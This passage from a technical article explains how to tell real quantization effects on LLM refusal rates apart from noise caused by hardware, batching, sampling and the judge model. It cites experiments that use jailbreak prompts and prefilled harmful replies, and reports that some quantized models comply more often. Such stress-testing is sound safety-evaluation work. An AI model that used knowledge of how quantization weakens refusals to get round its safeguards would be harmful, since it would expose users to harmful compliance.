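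Real tests can vary more. Banterhearts' two runs of the 4-bit Llama 3.2 3B, nominally on the same stack, differed by 6.8 points on 220 prompts. The limits also apply only to one model and one set of prompts, because another model may have more near-ties on the same requests. They describe only how much refusals already vary. An equivalence margin expresses a separate judgement about how large a change would matter to users.

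There appears to be no published standard for setting numerical tolerances between machines. IEEE 754 defines the results of individual floating-point operations but sets no tolerance for a model's output, including its refusals. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers agree on a common sampling algorithm and reference implementations. This would make runs easier to compare, but each evaluator would still have to choose a tolerance.

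## Separating a quantization effect from numerical noise

An evaluator who knows how much refusals vary between stacks must still decide whether a change after quantization exceeds that variation. In an invented example, an evaluator sends 400 harmful prompts to a model on one machine and to its quantized version on another. The quantized version complies with 18 prompts that the original refused and refuses 6 that the original complied with, a net loss of 12 refusals, or 3 percentage points. The evaluator then runs the original on the second machine, where it complies with 7 prompts it refused in its first run and refuses 5 it complied with.

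### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is the usual one for paired labels. It uses only the prompts that flipped. If b prompts flip one way and c the other, and both directions are equally likely, the flips behave like b + c tosses of a fair coin. The exact p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

p = 2 · Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), for k from 0 to the smaller of b and c

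C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The value of p is 0.023 for 18 and 6, and 0.77 for 7 and 5.

The first result is significant at the usual 5 percent level, but it is evidence only against the hypothesis that labels were equally likely to flip in either direction. Both the weights and the machine differed between the runs, so the imbalance could have come from quantization or from the stack. The p-value of 0.77 doesn't rule out a small stack effect, because 12 flips are too few to reveal one.

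The extra run fills a third cell of the two-by-two design that separates quantization from the stack. On the second machine, the quantized version refuses 12 − 2 = 10 fewer prompts than the original. Whether that loss is significant depends on which prompts flipped. If the 12 that flipped between machines are all among the 24 that flipped after quantization, the two versions on the second machine differ by 11 flips toward compliance and 1 toward refusal, and p is 0.006. If none of the 12 are among the 24, there are 23 flips toward compliance and 13 toward refusal, and p is about 0.13. The evaluator therefore has to keep the label of every prompt in every run, because significance can't be calculated from the totals alone.

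*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audits 17 claims of "negligible degradation" from method papers, model cards and vendors' documentation. Almost none came with a stated margin, a test and a large enough sample. In 1,707 paired comparisons from public evaluation records, the median share of answers that changed was about five times the median net change in accuracy. With 1,000 questions, a 5 percent flip rate and a 1-point net change, 50 answers would flip, 30 in one direction and 20 in the other, and p would be 0.20.

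### Repeating the comparison on several stacks

Suppose the evaluator now runs both versions on the second machine and gets a small p-value. The machine alone can no longer explain the difference, but the p-value accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts. It is evidence that another 400 prompts of the same kind would show a similar loss on that machine. Adding prompts would not show whether the loss also occurs on other stacks, because the evaluator has compared both versions on only one.

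Write Dⱼ for the change in refusals on stack j. Then

Dⱼ = δ + uⱼ

where δ is the average effect of quantization over all the stacks of interest and uⱼ is whatever is peculiar to stack j, including the way its near-ties happen to fall. One stack gives one value of D and no means of dividing it into δ and u. With J stacks, the evaluator can estimate δ by the mean of the Dⱼ and give it an interval of ± t · s/√J, where s is the standard deviation of the Dⱼ and t is 2.78 for five stacks.

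The table shows two invented outcomes for the 400 prompts. Both start with a loss of 12 refusals on the first stack.

| | Refusals lost on stacks 1 to 5 | Mean loss, points | 95% interval, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 12, 3, 9, −1, 7 | 1.5 | −0.1 to 3.1 |
| Outcome B | 12, 13, 11, 14, 10 | 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.5 |

In outcome A, the loss measured on the first stack was too large, and the average loss may be zero. In outcome B, the loss hardly depends on the stack. An evaluator who tested only on the first stack could not tell A from B.

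These intervals apply only to the 400 prompts used. To cover other prompts, the evaluator would have to resample prompts and stacks together. The stacks should span the range that users run, as they should when calibrating a tolerance. Five identical servers with the same container count as one stack. If quantized models follow different numerical schemes on different GPUs, as FP8 models do on the H100 and A100, the evaluator should estimate the effect separately for each scheme, because an average over both would not describe either one.

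Few published results let readers compare a quantization effect across even two stacks. In one that does, Abbas and colleagues ran SmolLM2-1.7B on an A10G data-centre GPU and a laptop GPU with 6 GB of memory. Converting the weights to NF4 reduced refusals of harmful requests by 18.5 points on the A10G and 18.8 on the laptop. The choice between these two GPUs therefore did not cause the drop for this model.

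### Rounding errors and random errors of the same size

A loss that recurs on every stack must come from the quantized weights, but any other disturbance of the same size could have the same effect as rounding. Kaya tested this possibility on Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, using MLX, Apple's machine-learning library, on one Apple M2 Pro computer. Every token matched when Kaya regenerated 100 replies from the BF16 weights of each of the first two models, so the stack added no noise of its own.

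Kaya first ran two tests to find shifts worth explaining. The first used the 562 harmful requests from the 8-bit comparison, with the start of a compliant answer already filled in. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24.2 percent of them, against 18.0 percent for the original, with 68 responses flipping toward harm and 33 away from it. The second used 400 jailbreak prompts, which the models answered without a prefilled opening. The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 percent of them, against 45.0 percent for the original, with 54 responses flipping to refusal and 13 to compliance. Each of these two models shifted significantly only in the test reported for it here, and Qwen3-4B did not shift significantly in either.

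Llama's apparent gain in safety at 4-bit came with a 5.7-point increase in refusals of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Kaya had not planned that comparison, and its p-value of 0.017 is uncorrected.

The main experiment starts from the rounding error. For a weight matrix W, let Q(W) be the same matrix after quantization and conversion back to ordinary numbers. The error is E = Q(W) − W. If a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.32, for example, its error is 0.02. Kaya then made 16-bit models that contain altered copies of this error:

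- The mirror, W − E, reverses every error, so the weight in the example becomes 0.28.
- Shuffled versions move the errors around at random within each group of 64 weights.
- Gaussian versions replace the errors with random noise and scale it so that each row of the matrix moves as far as it did under quantization.
- Scaled versions, W + aE, apply half or twice the error.

As a check, Kaya also made W + E, which should behave like the 4-bit version although it runs as a 16-bit model. The table shows the change, in points, in harmful or compliant replies relative to the BF16 original.

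| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, reply prefilled | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, as shipped | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| W + E | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirror | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

W + E reproduces both shifts, so the 4-bit kernels do not cause them. The shifts also grow steadily with the size of the error and reverse when its sign is reversed, although neither reversed result is significant alone. Flips from near-ties would be unlikely to produce this pattern. The random versions average +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, both indistinguishable from zero. Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift depends on the specific rounding error and is not a general response to damage.

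A perplexity check, a common shortcut, would probably miss the half-size error. The error changed the log-probability that Llama gave to harmless text by only 0.005 nats per token (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm), but compliance with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 points.

The comparison with random errors has a gap similar to the single-stack problem. Kaya's intervals come from resampling prompts, so they omit the variation between random errors. The six random versions of Llama have a standard deviation of 5.0 points. If such shifts follow a normal distribution, a seventh would land as far from the mean as the real 4-bit version about 15 percent of the time. For Qwen the figure is about 5 percent. Llama's shuffled versions alone average −4.8, nearly half the real shift. The scaling results still show that the pattern of these particular errors matters, but six draws are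 too few to show that rounding errors in general have a larger effect than random ones.

Kaya's practical conclusion, that each quantized version needs its own comparison with the original, holds under either interpretation. Results from other 4-bit methods support it. An AWQ version of Qwen2.5-3B shifted by +4.8 points, much like the default 4-bit version, while an AWQ version of Llama-3.2-3B shifted by only +1.0. When the Q4_K_M versions and the originals were both run in llama.cpp, neither model shifted significantly, but 15.8 percent of Qwen's labels and 11.5 percent of Llama's flipped.

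The llama.cpp runs also offer a rare direct comparison of engines. Kaya sent both engines the same token IDs, which ruled out chat template differences. With BF16 weights, the share of harmful or compliant responses differed between engines by 2.5 points for Qwen (p = 0.12) and 0.8 points for Llama (p = 0.66). Banterhearts found a 13-point gap between vLLM and Ollama for Llama 3.2 3B, but templates and settings could differ in that comparison. The two studies used different prompts and engines, but the contrast suggests that input and settings contributed more to the 13-point gap than arithmetic did.

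Kaya also measured how far the models' activations lay along a direction associated with refusal, but this kind of measure can't replace counting refusals. Although the 4-bit errors moved both models' activations along this direction as expected, several versions of Qwen moved almost as far without becoming more compliant. Across Qwen's 15 versions, the correlation between activations and behaviour was not significant. Llama's correlation was just significant (p = 0.047), but the version with twice the error, which had the largest change in behaviour, moved the wrong way.

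### Changes of plan, a broken version and a doubtful result

Kaya fixed the tests and decision rules before collecting the data they concern, which guards against choosing a favourable analysis afterwards. However, the plan consisted of dated entries in a private repository, whose history outsiders can see only on request. Kaya lists the departures from the plan. Kaya replaced a planned test of general knowledge with the likelihood of harmless text. The check of W + E originally used 150 prompts, on which Qwen's W + E version shifted by +0.7 points and the real one by +4.7. This was too few prompts to tell the two apart, so Kaya reran the check on all of them. The judge's agreement with the human labels fell below the planned threshold for two models, but Kaya did not label the further 100 pairs of replies set aside for that case. Based on the human labels, Qwen's shift was +19.4 points (interval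 6.0 to 33.4), three times the judge's figure.

Fresh prompts matter because large effects picked out of several tend to shrink when they are measured again. In the jailbreak test, Llama's 4-bit version shifted by −14.5 points on 200 development prompts, and Qwen3-4B's shifted by +10.0 (p = 0.0002). On 400 new prompts the shifts were −10.3 and +3.8, and Qwen3-4B's was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

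Kaya's GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-3B was broken. It lost 9.3 nats per token on harmless replies, which means the typical probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 11,000. The AWQ version lost 0.08 nats. Keeping some layers at 6 bits didn't help, so Kaya attributes the failure to the GPTQ procedure as applied to this model and excludes the version from every analysis. The GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-3B worked normally, losing 0.04 nats, and its jailbreak compliance rate fell by 5.2 percentage points. An evaluator who skipped the check on harmless text might have reported the broken version's results as evidence of what GPTQ does to safety.

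The Q8_0 version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with a net 11 fewer jailbreak prompts than the BF16 original in the same engine (2.8 percentage points, p = 0.027). But this was one of four GGUF comparisons. If none of the four had a real effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest of the four p-values by four, which gives 0.11.

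Kaya's 8-bit MLX version showed no significant shift on the same prompts (−1.3 points, interval −3.8 to +1.0). This is only limited evidence against a Q8_0 effect, because the MLX version has its own rounding errors and so does not retest the Q8_0 weights. The Q8_0 result of −2.8 points also lies within the MLX interval. The Q8_0 loss could be chance, a small real effect of those weights, or something particular to llama.cpp on this computer. Expanding the Q8_0 weights to 16 bits and running them in MLX would help distinguish the last two explanations.

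### Batches and padding at 8 bits

The stack and the quantization format can also interact, making one format far noisier than another. Abbas and colleagues tested eight small chat models in two formats from the bitsandbytes library. NF4 rounds only the weights, while LLM.int8() rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits. The exceptions in LLM.int8() are unusually large activation features, which it identifies across the whole batch and handles in 16 bits.

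They gave six of the models 500 questions, each with a correct and a made-up answer to choose between, and batched the questions in four ways. On three models, they also lengthened each question with padding, the filler tokens that make prompts in a batch equally long. The last two rows of the table come from a different comparison, in which they ran a whole evaluation on the A10G and then repeated it on the laptop GPU with different batches. All figures are the share of choices that changed.

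| What changed | FP16 | 8-bit, LLM.int8() | 4-bit, NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping into batches | at most 0.6% | 0.8–6.4% | at most 0.4% |
| Padding | at most 0.4% | 2.2–5.6% | at most 0.2% |
| GPU and batches, HaluEval questions | 0–0.2% | 1.8–7.2% | 0–0.1% |
| GPU and batches, social-bias questions | 0–0.2% | 4.0–10.4% | 0–0.5% |

Running the same questions in the same batches again changed no answers, so LLM.int8() is deterministic, but its output depends on how the questions are batched. For every 100 answers that quantizing a model to 8 bits changed, regrouping the questions changed between 57 and 119, and in two of the six models regrouping changed more answers than quantization did. An evaluator who counts flips between FP16 and LLM.int8() without fixing the batches could be counting mostly batch effects.

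To find the cause of the batch effect, Abbas and colleagues changed the threshold for large features. The effect persisted in five of six models when they turned off the special treatment of these features, so that each activation row was rounded independently of the others. It vanished in all six when they kept practically all activations in 16 bits. Rounding the activations is therefore enough to produce the effect. This fits the earlier argument that such rounding turns tiny differences into whole steps, and it contradicts the intuition that 8 bits must be steadier than 4. These tests ran partly on the laptop and partly on a T4, but all the settings for any one model ran on the same GPU.

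Refusals followed the same pattern. SmolLM2-1.7B responded to 520 harmful requests in their original order and in a shuffled order. Shuffling changed one refusal label in FP16 and 35 in LLM.int8(), 15 in one direction and 20 in the other. For Gemma-3-1B, it changed 7 labels in FP16 and 50 in LLM.int8(). A noisy format can still have a real effect, and the effect of 8-bit quantization on SmolLM2-1.7B was similar in three runs on two GPUs. Refusals rose by 9.2 points in the original order and 10.0 in the shuffled order on the laptop, and by 10.2 points on the A10G.

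### Seeds, temperature and the noise that remains at zero

Most services sample tokens at a temperature above 0, which adds much more noise than a change of kernel. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four unquantized models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. The table shows the share of prompts whose replies received more than one label.

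| Model | Five seeds, temperature 0 | Five seeds, temperature 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The flip rates of 18 to 28 percent cover 20 runs, so they are not comparable with a flip rate between an original and a quantized model, which covers only two runs. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.98. Two runs will disagree 3.9 percent of the time, but 20 runs will include at least one disagreement 33 percent of the time. Using three labels (refusal, partial help and compliance) also inflates the rate. Averaged over the models, 24.9 percent of prompts flipped with three labels, but only 11.4 percent did when Larsen counted partial help as refusal, and 17.8 percent when Larsen counted it as compliance.

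Greedy decoding does not use the seed, so replies at temperature 0 should not vary between seeds. Larsen measures stability as the share of a prompt's replies that have its most common label, and at temperature 0 it averaged 0.977 instead of 1, partly because the replies themselves changed. All five replies to a prompt were identical for 73.4 percent of prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 17.6 percent on Qwen 2.5 7B. The runs used vLLM 0.6.3 on an A100, with a batch size of 32 and no determinism settings. Larsen suspects floating-point effects in batched inference. This fits the evidence on batch size, but there is no record of which requests shared a batch.

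The judge also causes some of the flips. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to each of 154 prompts, but the judge gave mixed labels to nine of them, so nine of the model's 81 temperature-0 flips came from the judge alone. At the same rate, the judge would give mixed labels to about 51 of all 876 prompts even if the replies never changed. This extrapolation is rough, because prompts with identical replies may be easier to judge than the rest. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge gave mixed labels to only one of the 643 prompts with identical replies.

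Kaya used random sampling to measure how much of the label-flipping at 4 bits is ordinary variation. Two sampled runs of the same BF16 weights, at temperature 0.7, disagreed on 15.1 percent of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9 percent for Llama-3.2-3B. A BF16 run and a 4-bit run disagreed on 18.1 percent for Qwen and 19.4 percent for Llama. Neither increase is distinguishable from zero. The prompts again had the prefilled opening, so both disagreement rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

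Kaya also estimated each prompt's variance from three sampled runs. If a reply is harmful with probability q, the variance of its label is q(1 − q), and two runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). The increase in average variance after quantization was significant for Qwen (from 0.075 to 0.103) but not for Llama (from 0.091 to 0.101). So the 4-bit Qwen gave harmful replies more often and also varied more between runs. With its reply prefilled, the 4-bit Llama behaved like another sample of the original.

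In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine chat models in FP16, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ, at six temperatures from 0 to 1. A panel of six models judged the roughly 322,000 replies. At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed level or fell for seven of the nine models. The clearest loss was in SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, whose rate rose from 18.5 to 36.0 percent. Higher temperatures often changed the average rate only modestly but made individual decisions much less stable, with a flip rate of up to 53 percent at temperature 1.

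Crossing the factors also shows whether they make each other's effects worse. If quantization alone adds 5 points to the attack success rate and a higher temperature alone adds 4, the effects are additive if both changes together add 9. Prasad and Pal found that the combined effect was usually smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

Prasad and Pal's AWQ results are much milder than those of Kadadekar, who reported large drops in refusals for most AWQ and GPTQ versions. The two studies used different models and judges, and Kadadekar ran the original models in a different engine from the AWQ and GPTQ versions. Prasad and Pal varied the model, precision and temperature but not the stack, so their study cannot show how much of the disagreement the engine explains. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the number of bits, because they used different quantization methods for the 8-bit and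 4-bit versions.

### The judge's own stack

A judge model is also a language model, so its weights, engine, batch size and temperature can affect its labels. Kaya's main judge was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model at 4 bits, from the same family as one of the models under test, Qwen2.5-3B. Larsen's was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which runs on company hardware that outsiders don't control. Larsen left the judge at its default temperature of 1.0, and it gave different labels to 3.6 percent of pairs of identical replies from Qwen 2.5 7B across all temperatures. In the invented test of 400 prompts, that rate would produce about 14 flips without any change in the text, more than the 12 between the two machines. The rate for replies from Llama 3.1 8B was 0.44 percent, which would produce about two flips.

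Such noise adds flips in both directions and makes a real effect harder to detect. A judge that changes between the two arms is worse. If an evaluator labels the original model's replies in March and the quantized version's in June, after an engine update, any change in the judge's strictness will look like an effect of quantization, even in McNemar's test.

Quantizing the judge can change its verdicts too. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studies reward models, which score replies so that the higher-scoring of two wins. If m is the margin between two scores at full precision and σ is the typical change that quantization makes to such margins, the chance that the winner changes is roughly

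P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 50 percent for a tie and 2.3 percent for a margin of 2σ. In 30 combinations of reward model and quantization method, at least 89 percent of the flips had margins below 2σ. The formula worked less well for chat models acting as judges. For a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B it predicted that 23.6 percent of verdicts would flip, and 37.6 percent did, some of them with wide margins. A quantized judge may therefore misjudge clear cases as well as borderline ones.

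Even a repeatable detector can respond differently to the two versions, and Abbas and colleagues tried to measure this by combining automated and human labels. They sorted 12,480 replies to harmful requests into four groups by how a keyword detector and a safety classifier had labeled them. They then used the human labels to estimate the true refusal rate in each group and weighted the groups by their size at each precision. They estimated that refusals fell by 3.6 points at 4 bits, compared with 4.7 points according to the detector. By this estimate, the other 1.1 points were replies that people would still have called refusals.

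The correction assumes that, within each group, the human labels would be the same at 4 bits as at 16. If the true rate of harmful compliance were just 2.6 points lower at 4 bits in every group, the estimated rise in harmful compliance would disappear. The difference estimated from the 51 relevant human labels is +4.9 points, with an interval from −23.1 to +31.0, so a drop of 2.6 points remains possible. Abbas and colleagues suggest labelling the replies whose outcome changed, at both precisions. This would also provide the kind of hand review that exposed many false flips in the batch experiments.

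Most of the judge's noise is easy to control. The evaluator can store the replies from both versions, mix them in random order, and have the judge label them all in one session on one stack with greedy decoding. Including a few hundred duplicate replies shows how often the judge's label flips on identical text. Running the judge again on a second stack shows whether the measured effect of quantization depends on where the judge ran. This takes much less work than repeating the whole test because the replies are already stored.
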